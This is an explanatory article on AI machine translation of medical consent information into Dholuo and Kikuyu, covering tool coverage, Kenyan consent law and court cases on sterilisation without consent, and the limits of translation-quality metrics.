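# Informed consent and AI translation of medical information into low-resource languages

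## How machine translation enters medical care in Dholuo and Kikuyu

Informed consent is a person's agreement to treatment or research after receiving and understanding the information the law requires. In Kenya, most medical information is originally in English, and clinicians pass it on in English or Swahili, the two official languages. Many patients are most comfortable in one of the country's sixty or so other languages, and some of the information now reaches them through machine translation, which is translation by software. A translation's fidelity is how fully it preserves the information in the source that bears on the patient's decision or safety.

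### The two languages

Dholuo is the Nilotic language of the Luo people, who live around the eastern shore of Lake Victoria in Kenya and Tanzania. It has about 4.2 million speakers by older counts, though the 2019 census recorded just over 5 million Luo in Kenya alone. Most datasets label the language "Luo". Kikuyu, or Gikuyu, is an unrelated Bantu language of central Kenya with around 8 million speakers, more than any other indigenous language in the country. Swahili is also Bantu, so some of the patterns a system learns from plenty of Swahili training data carry over to Kikuyu. Dholuo's close relatives, Acholi, Alur and Adhola, are spoken across the border in Uganda and also have little digital text.

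Patients cannot always understand a clinician who speaks their country's official language. In *Why don’t illiterate women in rural, Northern Tanzania, access maternal healthcare?*, women who spoke only Sukuma said they could not understand health workers who addressed them in Swahili, and were therefore afraid to go to the clinic. *Women’s experiences of communication with medical staff* reports that staff in a Zambian hospital used local languages with women who had emergency caesareans, but these were the languages spoken in the capital, which women from remoter places did not know. Neither study covers Kenya or shows how many Luo or Kikuyu patients have similar difficulty. But they suggest why Kenyan health workers, who have a duty to explain things in a language the patient understands where possible, cannot always meet it by speaking Swahili.

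### A consent passage

The following short English text illustrates what a nurse might read to a woman before a sterilisation. It does not come from any hospital's form.

> The operation is meant to be permanent. About 1 in 200 women may still become pregnant. You may refuse the operation and still receive all other care.

| Words in the passage | What they carry |
|---|---|
| "still become pregnant" | the risk |
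| "1 in 200" | the number |
| "about", "may" (second sentence) | the hedge, which marks how certain the statement is |
| "You may refuse it and still receive all other care" | the right to refuse |

"Meant to be" is also a hedge, because it states an aim, not a guarantee. "May" expresses possibility in the second sentence and permission in the third. A translation can lose any of these meanings and still be grammatical, so a patient who sees only the translation has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

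### What a low-resource language lacks

A low-resource language has little digital text or speech for AI systems to learn from. Lopez Vera (2026), in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, also includes a shortage of annotated material, such as recordings with transcripts, in the definition. The number of speakers is a poor guide to whether a language is low-resource. Kikuyu, for example, has more speakers than Danish but far less text online.

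The scarcest material for translation is parallel text, meaning the same sentences in two languages, matched line by line. Dedicated translation systems learn from this text. An encoder converts the English sentence into numbers that represent each word in its context. A decoder then produces the translation piece by piece, using the English sentence and the output so far to compute a probability for each possible next piece. Training compares these probabilities with a human translation and adjusts the system to make the human's wording more likely. NLLB, an open system from Meta that covers about 200 languages, including Dholuo and Kikuyu, works this way.

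A large language model learns to translate less directly. Its developers train it to predict the next piece of text in a huge, mixed collection, most of it in a few major languages, and then train it to follow instructions. When a user asks for a translation, the model produces text that is likely to follow the request. It can learn from Dholuo text that nobody has translated, which is an advantage when parallel text is scarce.

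Both kinds of system, however, have trouble with rare words. A system can estimate probabilities well for a word that appears thousands of times in varied training sentences, but it must still produce an output for a word that appears only twice. The likeliest output is then often something more common, such as a general word in place of a medical one or an unqualified statement in place of a qualified one. Fluency is easier to learn because it requires only text in the target language, so the output can read smoothly well before it is reliable.

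In *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) looked for a way to measure the shortage without seeing the training data. They ran 15 models on 22 language pairs, with 3,000 examples for each. They also counted how many of each model's tokens (the word fragments it uses to process text) appeared in a sample of each language. Arabic sentences, for instance, used 2,469 of one model's 151,669 tokens, or 1.63%. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had notably low shares in nearly every model, and translation quality, measured by an automatic score called COMET, dropped on pairs that involved them. The correlation between token share and quality ranged from 0.47 to 0.72 in all but one model version. NLLB was more even across languages than models trained mostly on English or Chinese data.

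Qian and Scherrer did not test Dholuo or Kikuyu, and the three languages with the lowest shares all have their own scripts. Dholuo and Kikuyu use Latin letters, so a model would split their words into fragments it also uses for English, and a count of this kind would probably make the two languages look better represented than they are. Under the first prompt they tried, Qian and Scherrer also found that some models returned explanatory text instead of a clean translation, and this observation needs no such adjustment for Kenya. A patient reading a consent form could not tell such additions from the doctor's own words.

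### Which tools support which language

Google Translate has used several of these methods in turn. Caswell (2020), in *Google Translate adds five languages*, explained that the service learned from existing translations, mostly on the web, and that languages without much web content had been hard to add. In 2022 Google added 24 languages by "zero-shot" translation. MultiLingual's *24 languages added to Google Translate using zero-shot translation* reported that this method trains a model on text in a single language, with no translated examples. Google added Dholuo on June 27, 2024. Caswell (2024), in *110 new languages are coming to Google Translate*, listed it, as Luo, among the 110 languages Google added using its PaLM 2 language model. The two kinds of system have since become harder to tell apart, and Qian and Scherrer class Google Translate as a translation model of the newer sort.

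Citizen Digital's *Google Translate now supports Dholuo* quotes Caswell, a Google engineer, who expected "some silly mistakes" but called the new languages "generally useful and right most of the time" after testing with native speakers. He added that for languages with several dialects or spellings, the output leans towards the variety most common online but mixes in others. Being right most of the time may be good enough for a menu, but consent requires every sentence to be right. If, hypothetically, nine in ten sentences were correct and errors were independent, all three sentences of the consent passage would be correct about 73 times in 100.

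Kikuyu, by contrast, was still absent from Google Translate's 249 languages and varieties as of November 2026. Google announced voice features for 15 more African languages on October 28, 2024 (the date given in Global Voices' *Why tech giants must do more for African language inclusion*, 2024). The EastAfrican's *Google adds Kikuyu, Somali to search, translate features on Africa focus* gave many readers the impression that Translate now handled Kikuyu, although the article itself limited Kikuyu to voice search and Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. Google's announcement also lists Kikuyu for voice search and voice typing, but includes neither Kikuyu nor Luo among the new languages for dictation in Translate.

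Google Translate can translate written text for Dholuo speakers. Kikuyu speakers can dictate a message in Kikuyu on an Android phone, but they need another system, such as NLLB or a general language model, to translate it.

Speech data followed on February 2, 2026, when Google launched WAXAL, an open collection of African speech, in Nairobi. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* named both Dholuo and Kikuyu among its languages. At launch it held over 11,000 hours of speech, about 1,250 of them transcribed. Siyavora and Diack (2026), in *WAXAL*, described an enlarged release of 27 languages in March. *Google AI Now Understands Kikuyu, Dholuo and Luganda* (Olage, 2026) makes a claim in its title that the data do not support for Kikuyu or Dholuo. Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *WAXAL*, include Dholuo (listed as Luo, 11.95 hours) and Kikuyu (13.02 hours) only among the studio recordings for synthetic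 voices, with eight speakers each. Neither is among the 19 languages with recordings for speech recognition. WAXAL can therefore help a machine speak Dholuo and Kikuyu, but developers need other data to build one that recognises what a patient says in them.

### Routes to the patient

The longest-established route is the translated document, such as a consent form, leaflet or discharge sheet. Its typical errors are omissions and wrong words, and a single error reaches every patient who receives the document. However, the text stays on paper, so a speaker of the language can check it. In a review of recent studies, *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, Briva-Iglesias (2026) found that written translation was the best-researched use, and warned of clinically meaningful omissions and of mistranslations hidden by fluent output. In one comparison of discharge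 instructions in Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali, AI translations matched professional ones on adequacy and severity of errors only in Spanish. Of the four languages, Somali is the closest to Dholuo and Kikuyu in data and geography, though it belongs to a different language family from both.

Clinics often want the text simplified as well, and a language model can translate and simplify it at the same time. But even if the model's Dholuo is good, shortening the consent passage might reduce "about 1 in 200 women may still become pregnant" to a statement that the operation prevents pregnancy.

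In live machine interpreting, speech recognition turns the speaker's voice into text, a translation system translates the text, and a synthetic voice reads out the result. Errors from each step can add up, as Briva-Iglesias points out for spoken systems generally. Diack and colleagues tested three speech recognisers on people describing pictures in 19 African languages. Even after extra training on each language, average word error rates (wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken) were between 42% and 51%. Many of these errors were harmless spelling variants, and an AI judge gave one recogniser's output an average of 0.74 out of 1 for keeping the meaning. But some errors changed the meaning, as when an Akan description of women standing became one of women at a shop counter. Before the extra training, one recogniser turned some Malagasy descriptions into fluent English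 or French that had nothing to do with the picture, including one that began "Hello, my name is Lela". These were fairly small models, and several are years old, so current commercial systems may do better. But a frightened patient in a noisy ward is harder to transcribe than someone describing a picture.

The synthetic voice that reads the translation aloud is also imperfect. Diack and colleagues tested synthetic speech in Acholi, which Dholuo speakers can largely understand, by having a speech recogniser transcribe it and comparing the transcript with the original script. With their best voice, about 32% of the words were transcribed wrongly, a figure that includes the recogniser's errors as well as the voice's.

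Translation in conversation has further problems. Lopez Vera argues that systems trained mostly on non-medical data tend towards literal renderings, which can make cautious advice sound definite or urgent advice sound optional, and that the same term may be translated differently within one conversation. An unsure human interpreter can stop and ask, but the software gives its guesses without marking them as uncertain. Mistranslation can also mislead the clinician. In *Asylum seekers’ and refugees’ experiences of accessing health care*, a refugee from the Middle East recalled a doctor who relied on Google Translate and suspected a stroke when the problem was a tooth. A consent discussion based on that suspicion would have been about the wrong illness, even if the rest of it was translated well.

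Patients can also text questions to an AI chatbot without a clinician present, as with PROMPTS, a Kenyan messaging service for pregnant women and new mothers. Some chatbots translate the patient's question into English, generate an answer in English, and translate it back. This lets the model work in the language of most of its medical training data and leaves an English record that a clinician can read, but it requires two translations instead of one. Suppose a woman asks whether she can still get other care if she refuses the sterilisation, and the translation into English omits "if she refuses". The model may then give a correct answer about care after the operation. Both the English record and the translated answer would look fine, but she would still not know that she may refuse.

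In the remaining route, the patient writes in Dholuo or Kikuyu and the model answers in the same language, with no translation step. The answer may still differ from the one a patient would get in another language, because a model's medical accuracy and how often it adds warnings may vary between languages. It might give a wrong failure rate or not mention failure at all. Since the answer never had an English version, finding such an error takes someone who knows both the medicine and the language.

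## What the law requires a patient to understand

Section 8 of Kenya's Health Act of 2017 lists what a health care provider must tell a patient, and section 9 forbids treatment unless the patient agrees after hearing it. If a translation into Dholuo or Kikuyu leaves out part of this information, the patient's consent is in doubt.

### Sections 8 and 9 of the Health Act

Kenya Law's *Health Act* (2017), the official text, requires a provider to explain four things:

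- the patient's health status
- the procedures and treatment options generally available
- the benefits, risks, costs and consequences generally associated with each option
- the right to refuse what the provider recommends, and the implications, risks and legal consequences of refusing

A provider may withhold only the health status, and only on substantial evidence that disclosing it would harm the patient's interests.

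Section 8(2) requires the provider, "where possible", to give the information in a language the patient understands and in a way that takes account of her literacy. This duty falls on health facilities as well as individual clinicians. Section 12 also requires providers to explain a patient's health status in a manner that matches her understanding. That duty is not qualified by "where possible", but it does not extend to risks or options.

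Section 9 of the Act defines informed consent as consent from a person with legal capacity "who has been informed as provided for in section 8". This cross-reference matters for translated explanations because it makes the section 8 list part of the definition of consent.

Providers may treat without consent in an emergency, under a law or court order, where leaving someone untreated would seriously endanger public health, or where delay might cause death or irreversible damage and the patient has not refused. If a patient cannot consent, someone she has authorised in writing, someone with legal authority or her next of kin may consent for her. None of these exceptions mentions language.

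A provider may also ask a patient who refuses treatment to confirm her refusal formally, and section 13 obliges her to sign a discharge certificate or a release of liability on request. A Luo patient who turns down an operation may therefore be given another document in English, which could limit what she can claim later.

This version of the Act was in force until July 10, 2022, but the High Court quoted both sections in the same words in December 2022 and September 2023. *The Quality Healthcare and Patient Safety Bill, 2025* (Kenya Ministry of Health, 2025) would create a patient-safety authority. It defines an "adverse event" as unintended harm from medical management rather than disease, which seems broad enough to include harm from a mistranslated instruction.

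### LAW v Marura Maternity and Nursing Home

The fullest Kenyan discussion of these sections is in a sterilisation case, *LAW & 2 others v Marura Maternity and Nursing Home* (2022), reported by Kenya Law. It describes a woman known by her initials, LAW, who earned about 150 shillings a day and had left school after Class 3. In 2006, while pregnant with her second child, she tested positive for HIV. Staff at a Nairobi health centre told her not to have more children and advised a caesarean to protect the baby. She could not afford the operation, which cost 10,000 shillings, so she paid 300 shillings for two vouchers, marked "CS" and "TL", to use at the Marura nursing home.

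CS stood for caesarean section and TL for tubal ligation, an operation that closes the fallopian tubes. LAW testified that nobody at the nursing home discussed family planning with her before taking her to theatre. A doctor there gave her an injection in the back and asked whether she knew that she was being sterilised. She said yes. Her husband died later that year. She remarried in 2010 and could not conceive, and doctors at a medical camp found that her tubes were blocked. It was only then that she went back to the community health worker who had given her the vouchers and asked what the letters meant.

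Under cross-examination, LAW agreed that she had known she was being sterilised and that it had to do with family planning. She had not known the most important fact, that sterilisation was permanent. Her "yes" in the operating theatre truthfully answered the doctor's question but did not show whether she understood this.

The nursing home's witness, a director who had worked there as a nurse, testified that the operation was reversible. The court preferred the medical experts, who said it was not. If this witness had explained the operation to LAW, even a flawless translation would have given her false information in her own language.

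The nursing home argued that it was only a contractor in a voucher scheme and that LAW had consented before she arrived. Justice A. C. Mrima held that consent does not transfer between facilities. The Act makes each provider responsible, partly so that one provider does not repeat another's mistake. In her case, a new explanation could have corrected the advice that a woman with HIV should not have children, which the court called medically inaccurate. Except in emergencies, a hospital that receives a referred patient must give its own explanation and obtain consent again, even if a village clinic has already given an excellent explanation in Dholuo.

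The nursing home also produced a consent form. The person who had obtained the consent gave no evidence about how they had done so, and the home's witness maintained that a consent letter in the file was sufficient proof. The judge had "serious doubts" about the form and found that LAW had not given informed consent.

In paragraph 187 he listed fourteen steps for obtaining consent properly. The provider first finds out the patient's age, capacity, literacy and background, and the language she wishes to use, with an interpreter "if need be". If she is a child or lacks capacity, the provider turns to someone who may legally consent for her. The provider then explains the matters in section 8, as far as possible in a dialogue and without technical language. The patient must be free from pressure and have time to think, unless it is an emergency, and she must consent in writing.

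Some of these steps go further than the Act. Section 9 does not require writing. Section 8 calls for a language the patient understands, while under paragraph 187 the provider asks which language she wishes to use. Many Luo and Kikuyu patients can follow simple conversations in Swahili, such as buying a bus ticket, and would probably say yes if a provider asked only whether they understood it.

LAW's poverty and lack of schooling placed a greater duty on her providers. The judge held that they had to break the information down, convey it in a language she understood and check that she had understood it. He found violations of her rights to equality, dignity, reproductive health care and family life, and awarded her 3 million shillings, with the nursing home to pay 70% and the county health executive 30%.

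The judgment has weaknesses as a guide to translation. The judge held the nursing home to the standards of the Health Act, although LAW's operation took place eleven years before the Act, and an appeal court might not do the same. The outcome also didn't depend on which language anyone spoke. "A language she understood" could equally mean plain words or a different language, though the mention of an interpreter shows that the judge had both in mind.

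### Signed forms in later Kenyan cases

Nine months later Mrima decided a similar petition by four women with HIV, two of whom said they could not read the forms they had signed and nobody had explained them. In Kenya Law's *SWK & 4 others v Médecins Sans Frontières* (2023), another petitioner said a nurse gave her a form the evening before her caesarean and told her it was for that operation. She learned while recovering that she had been sterilised. She had reached the fourth year of secondary school and sat examinations in English and Swahili, so she could probably have read the form, but she testified that she was in pain and did not know what she was signing.

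The women also said that staff had made food rations and formula milk depend on proof of sterilisation. The Mathare clinic run by Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, denied this. Other patients supported the clinic, and one said that counsellors had told her the operation was permanent before she chose it. The judge believed the women. The clinic had produced no evidence of what its counsellors told them, and the facilities that performed the operations had produced no consent forms. He awarded each woman 3 million shillings.

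In the SWK judgment, a doctor's statement referred to the operation by a Swahili name, *kufungwa kuzaa*, roughly "being closed off from giving birth". Like the English "having your tubes tied", the name does not mention that the operation is permanent, and something closed can usually be reopened. The clinic held its counselling sessions in English and Swahili. If the everyday name leaves out permanence even in Swahili, a translator working into Dholuo or Kikuyu cannot safely rely on the common name in those languages.

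SWK repeats long passages of the Marura judgment, so both cases rest on the same judge's reasoning. Other judges have since also considered whether patients who signed consent forms had given informed consent.

In June 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled in Qureshi v Parker, a case about a hysterectomy at the Aga Khan hospital in Nairobi in 2006. The patient had understood the consent form to cover her uterus and ovaries, The Standard reported, but the surgeon also removed her cervix, according to Deneys' *Medical negligence Kenyan court awards record damages for unauthorised surgery poor care*, a law firm's note on the case. The court held that medical abbreviations and the lack of a clear explanation made the consent insufficient, and no nurse had witnessed the form. The judge was Alexander Muteti (Walter, 2025, *Hospital ordered to pay woman Ksh.157M for medical negligence*).

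Abbreviations are a particular problem for machine translation. TAH, a common one for this kind of surgery, stands for "total abdominal hysterectomy", and "total" means that the cervix is removed too. Translation software may well copy the three letters unchanged into a Dholuo text, where they would mean as little as "TL" did on a voucher.

Consent to one procedure does not cover another. In December 2025, Kagonye reported in *Ladnan Hospital ordered to pay woman Sh3 million for ovaries removal* on a surgeon who had a patient's permission to remove her uterus but also removed both ovaries. He said he had found possibly cancerous tumours and could not ask her while she was under anaesthetic. Justice Lawrence Mugambi held that the surgeon had violated her rights to health care, dignity and freedom from psychological torture.

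Kenyans.co.ke's *Nairobi Mother Awarded Ksh7.5 Million in Tragic Hospital Negligence Case* describes a case Mugambi had also heard, in which staff at Pumwani Maternity Hospital removed a woman's uterus without her consent. They told her the next day that they had done so and that her baby had died. Dawan Africa's *High Court orders Ladnan Hospital to pay Sh3m over non consensual surgery* (2025) presents the Pumwani ruling as confirming that a signed form is not enough without a meaningful explanation. That fits the other judgments, but the article may not be fully reliable, since it dates the Ladnan operation to 2025 while Kagonye's account points to 2019.

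Claims of this kind continue. KELIN's *Petition E695 of 2024 CN & AGM vs Nairobi Women's Hospital* alleges that a tubal ligation was performed without informed consent during an emergency caesarean. KELIN, a Kenyan legal network, was also a petitioner in LAW's case.

When the two sides disagree about what a doctor said, a judge often has only their word for it. The Standard's *Court slaps Aga Khan Hospital Sh1.6 million for negligence* reports a case in which the hospital maintained that the doctor had explained the risk and that the patient and her husband had signed, which the other side disputed. A translation app that saves its output would at least keep a record of the words, though a hospital might not always want one.

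### South African and British law

Kenya's section 8 closely follows section 6 of South Africa's National Health Act of 2003. Both list the same four kinds of information, make the same exception for health status and include the words "where possible" in the duty to use a language the patient understands. Section 7 of the South African Act also defines informed consent by reference to the information in section 6. A Kenyan court would therefore give some weight to a South African ruling on a poor translation, though the ruling would not bind it.

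South African judges had already distinguished knowing about a risk from understanding it. In Castell v De Greeff (1994), which both sides cited in the Marura case, the court required that a patient know of the risk, appreciate its nature and extent, and consent to all of it, including its consequences. Mrima quoted another South African decision, Oldwage v Louwrens, on the duty to warn of material risks. He attributed it to the Constitutional Court, but it came from the High Court in Cape Town. Castell is the safer authority because South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal overturned Oldwage in 2005.

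The best-known modern test of what counts as a material risk comes from Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board, a 2015 UK Supreme Court case. Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which tends to produce large babies. Her risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders stick during birth, was 9–10%. Her obstetrician did not mention it, because the chance of serious injury to the baby was small and she thought most women told of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

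The court held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

Section 8 calls for the risks "generally associated" with each option, which a good printed leaflet could supply. Montgomery requires attention to the individual patient. For a woman who wants sterilisation because another pregnancy might kill her, the 1-in-200 failure rate may be the most important number in the consent passage. Software that simplifies the passage as it translates cannot take her reason into account.

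Mrima quoted the British judgment in Montgomery for the principle that the doctor's role involves dialogue and comprehensible information, and that bombarding a patient with technical details does not fulfil the duty. He left out the end of the sentence, which adds that routinely demanding her signature on a consent form does not fulfil it either.

### Consent to research

The rules for medical research are stricter about language, perhaps because a participant may take risks for other people's benefit. Much health research in Kenya depends on American public money and so must follow American regulations. Under 45 CFR 46.116, researchers must give information in language the participant can understand and organise it to aid understanding, instead of listing isolated facts.

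The next section, 46.117, allows a "short form" when a full written consent form is impractical. The researcher explains the study aloud in front of a witness, following a written summary that an ethics board has approved. The participant then signs the short form, which states that this explanation took place. The witness signs both documents, the researcher signs the summary, and the participant receives copies. Under US guidance for participants who do not speak English, the short form must be in a language they understand, the witness should be fluent in both that language and English, and the full English consent form may serve as the summary.

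This makes it possible to enrol a Dholuo speaker without translating a twenty-page document. But the Dholuo paper she takes home may state only that someone explained the study to her, while the risks are described only in English. In that case, she hears the risks once, through an interpreter, and cannot look them up later.

ICH E6(R3), the international standard for clinical trials adopted in January 2025, calls for clear, concise information in simple language. If a participant cannot read, an impartial witness must attend the whole consent discussion. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, revised in 2024, requires "plain language" and attention to each person's communication needs. It also requires researchers to ensure that the person has understood before seeking consent.

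In Kenya, the National Commission for Science, Technology and Innovation accredits the ethics committees that approve studies. These committees commonly ask for consent forms in both English and the participants' languages. They often also ask for a back-translation, in which the Dholuo or Kikuyu form is translated back into English for comparison with the original. Someone therefore reviews the translation before any participant sees it. The Health Act does not set up a similar review for ordinary hospital consent forms, although an operation may be more dangerous than a study.

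The best-known dispute over language and research consent began in Kano, Nigeria, during a meningitis epidemic in 1996. Pfizer tested its new antibiotic Trovan on about 200 sick children, giving half of them Trovan and the other half ceftriaxone, an established drug. Five children died in the Trovan group and six in the ceftriaxone group, and others were left with blindness, deafness, paralysis or brain damage.

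Families sued Pfizer in New York, alleging that its own protocol required staff to offer or read consent documents to them, and that staff had done so in neither English nor Hausa, the families' language. They also said that nobody had told them the treatment was experimental, or that Médecins Sans Frontières was providing an effective standard treatment for free at the same site. Pfizer maintained that local nurses had explained the trial and obtained oral consent. In Abdullahi v Pfizer (2009), a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that international law prohibits medical experiments without consent, and that the families could sue on that basis. The parties settled in 2011, so no American court decided what the nurses had said.

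Tens of millions of people speak Hausa, and many people in Kano could have explained the trial in it. The same goes for Dholuo in Kisumu. The families described a failure to use the language at all, which better translation software would not have prevented. The case also shows the value of a record, because there was no signed document from the families in either language and each side could give its own account of the conversation.

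### Does a signature on a mistranslated form count?

In contract law, a signature usually binds a person whether or not she has read the document. The Marura nursing home argued for something similar, citing LM v Government of Namibia (2012), another sterilisation case, to support its claim that signing a form signifies consent. But the court in that case had ruled for the women on consent even though they had signed forms, and Namibia's Supreme Court upheld that ruling in 2014.

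None of the Kenyan judgments depended on a translated document, so we can only infer how a court would treat a mistranslated form. A useful guide is the English case Chatterton v Gerson (1981), in which a judge held that consent is real if the patient understands in broad terms what the doctor will do. A doctor who leaves out risks may be negligent, but the consent is still valid.

Under this rule, two errors in translating the sterilisation passage would have very different consequences. If the Dholuo version describes the operation as a family planning method that can later be reversed, a woman who signs the form has not consented to sterilisation. If it correctly describes a permanent operation but omits the "1 in 200" figure, her consent would probably be valid under English law, and the question would be whether someone had been careless. She would usually also have to show that the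 missing figure would have changed her decision.

Kenya's Act leaves less room for this distinction. Section 9 defines informed consent by reference to all of section 8, so a patient who was never told the risks has arguably not given informed consent at all. A hospital could answer that section 9 also refers to "all reasonable steps" and that it reasonably trusted a reputable translation tool. That may reduce the hospital's blame, but the patient still lacks the information, and section 9(1) bans treatment without informed consent whatever steps the hospital took. This strict reading seems right for errors about what the operation is, whether it is permanent and whether the patient may refuse. For a slightly wrong figure on a trivial risk, a court would probably look for a way to avoid the strict reading, and it should. Liability for translation errors is a separate question.

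The words "where possible" qualify the choice of language in section 8(2), but not the provider's duty to inform the patient under section 8(1) or the definition of consent. If no one can explain an operation in a language the patient understands, the provider may have an excuse under section 8(2), but still has no informed consent and must find an exception in section 9 or wait. The Marura judgment gives serious illness and mental incapacity as examples of being "unable" to consent, and treats language as a reason to bring in an interpreter. This weighs against any argument by a hospital that such a patient is "unable" to consent and that her English-speaking son could therefore sign as next of kin.

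Applied to every procedure, this reading would be harsh. A small clinic with no Dholuo speaker on duty cannot postpone every blood test, and Parliament presumably had such clinics in mind when it kept the South African wording. For routine care with little risk, gestures and simple Swahili may have to do. Sterilisation is much more serious. The guidelines of the International Federation of Gynaecology and Obstetrics (FIGO), which Mrima quoted, state that sterilisation to prevent a future pregnancy is never an emergency. They also call for information in the language in which the woman communicates, without the qualifier "where possible". Kenya's Patients' Rights Charter of 2013 likewise promises full and accurate information in a language the patient understands, with an exception only for emergencies.

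What is possible also depends on the tools and people available. Since Google Translate added Dholuo in 2024, a hospital can less easily claim that it had no way to translate into the language. But "possible" should also include calling a Dholuo-speaking nurse from the next ward. A hospital that could have called the nurse but used an app instead would find it hard to argue that nothing better was available.

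### Disclosure and understanding

Most of these rules mix two requirements: that the provider disclose information and that the patient understand it. A third party can check disclosure against a record of what the provider said or wrote, but can find out what the patient understood only by asking her. The rules differ in how far they go beyond disclosure.

| Rule | Wording on language | Must someone make sure the patient understands? |
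|---|---|---|
| Kenya's Health Act, section 8 | a language she understands, "where possible", with regard to literacy | not expressly |
| Marura | the language she wishes to use, with an interpreter if need be | yes, the provider must check |
| Montgomery | comprehensible information, given in dialogue | reasonable care to make her aware |
| 45 CFR 46.116 | language understandable to the participant | not expressly, but the form must help her understand |
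| Declaration of Helsinki (2024) | plain language, suited to her needs | yes, before the researcher asks for consent |

Patients forget, feel afraid or prefer not to hear the details, and a doctor cannot formally test them on what they were told. If any misunderstanding voided consent, surgery would be nearly impossible. Courts therefore tend to ask whether the provider explained things clearly and made a reasonable effort to check that the patient understood.

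This compromise does not address translation errors. A patient can fully understand what she is told and still be misinformed because the translation is wrong. If the Dholuo text wrongly says that her operation can be reversed, and a nurse asks her in Dholuo to repeat the explanation, she will say that it can be reversed and pass the check. Only someone who also knows the English text, or the medicine, can catch the error. An accurate translation can also fail if the patient cannot read it or does not know the medical words. Checking the translation is therefore a separate task from checking the patient's understanding, and a signature is not evidence of either accuracy or understanding.

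### What a translation must carry

The checklist below combines section 8 with what the judgments and guidelines add to it. Every example except the one in the last row concerns the sterilisation.

| What must survive | Where the requirement comes from | What the patient should be able to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Her condition and the reason for the proposal | section 8(1)(a); Marura | what HIV does and does not mean for a future pregnancy |
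| The procedure and its limits | Qureshi v Parker; the Ladnan ruling | the surgeon will close both tubes and remove nothing else |
| Consequences, above all permanent ones | section 8(1)(c); Marura | she should not expect to become pregnant again |
| Material risks, with their numbers | section 8(1)(c); Montgomery | about 1 in 200 women may still become pregnant |
| How certain each statement is | the Act's definition of "risk" as a "probability or threat" | "about" and "may" are estimates, not promises |
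| Other options | section 8(1)(b) | reversible contraception exists |
| Costs | section 8(1)(c) | what she will have to pay for each option |
| The right to refuse and what follows from refusing | section 8(1)(d) | she may say no, and what saying no would mean for her health |
| Other care does not depend on agreeing | FIGO guidelines | she will still get her caesarean and her HIV medicine |
| In research, that it is research and that she may leave | Declaration of Helsinki; 45 CFR 46.116 | the treatment is experimental, and she can withdraw at any time |

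Even in English, the short consent passage would not cover everything on this list, because it leaves out the woman's condition, the other options, the costs and the medical consequences of refusing. A reviewer who compared a Dholuo translation with it line by line could find nothing missing, but the patient would still not have been told everything section 8 requires.

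## How accurately machines translate into Dholuo and Kikuyu

Before a hospital relies on machine translation for this information, it needs to know how often the Dholuo or Kikuyu text means the same as the English. Researchers usually report an average score over hundreds or thousands of sentences. Either people who know both languages rate each translation, or a program compares it with a professional translator's version of the same sentence, called the reference. Programs cost very little to run, so most published figures for Dholuo and Kikuyu come from them, and those figures depend a good deal on how the program calculates the score.

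### Word and letter overlap

The most common score, BLEU, measures how much of the machine's wording also occurs in the reference:

> BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the corresponding shares for sequences of two, three and four words. BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference. In that case it equals e^(1 − r/c), where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the output in words.

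Another score, chrF, applies the same idea to sequences of one to six letters:

> chrF = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

P is the average share of the output's letter sequences that occur in the reference, and R is the average share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output. R has more weight, so missing material lowers the score more than added material does. The variant chrF++ also counts single words and word pairs.

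chrF, which scores matching letters, suits Kikuyu because one long verb can express the subject, the tense and a negative. If one letter of that verb is wrong, BLEU counts the whole word as wrong, while chrF still counts the correct letters. *Nsanku* (Moore, Owusu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 language models on 43 Ghanaian languages and reported both scores, using BLEU for comparison with earlier work and chrF because it handles complex word forms better.

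Neither score measures meaning. Suppose a leaflet should read "Do not stop taking the tablets even if you feel better", which has 11 words, and the output drops "not". (English stands in here for Dholuo or Kikuyu.) All ten words of the output occur in the reference, so precision is 10/10. Ten of the reference's 11 words occur in the output, so recall is 10/11. The usual way to combine the two is the F1 score:

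> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.909 / 1.909 ≈ 0.95

The table compares this output with a correct paraphrase.

| Output | Word-overlap F1 | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do stop taking the tablets even if you feel better | 0.95 | 82 | 90 |
| Keep taking the tablets even if you feel better | 0.80 | 69 | 83 |

The output that tells the patient to stop her treatment scores better than the correct one on all three metrics. The error affects the score even less in a longer text. If a 500-word leaflet loses the same word, its F1 is still about 0.999. Dholuo marks a negative command with the short word *kik*, and Kikuyu usually marks it with a prefix on the verb, so in both languages the same reversal can depend on a few letters.

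### Scores from trained models

Learned metrics are an attempt to get closer to meaning. The best known is COMET, which Wang, Adelani and colleagues (2023), in *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET*, adapted for African languages. An encoder, like the one in a dedicated translation system, converts the source sentence, the output and the reference into three lists of numbers called embeddings. COMET combines them into a single list, and a small neural network turns that list into a quality score. Developers train the network on translations that people have already rated, adjusting it to make this quantity as small as possible:

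> error = average of (predicted score − human score)²

Some versions score the output against the source, without a reference translation. This is called quality estimation, and it is the only kind of automatic score a clinic can use when it has no professional translation to compare with.

LaBSE, short for "language-agnostic BERT sentence embedding", involves no human ratings. It converts each text into an embedding, and researchers then take the cosine of the angle between two of them:

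> similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides that sum by the lists' lengths. Texts with identical embeddings score 1. Two sentences that give opposite instructions about the same tablets can still score close to 1, because they share a topic and nearly all their words.

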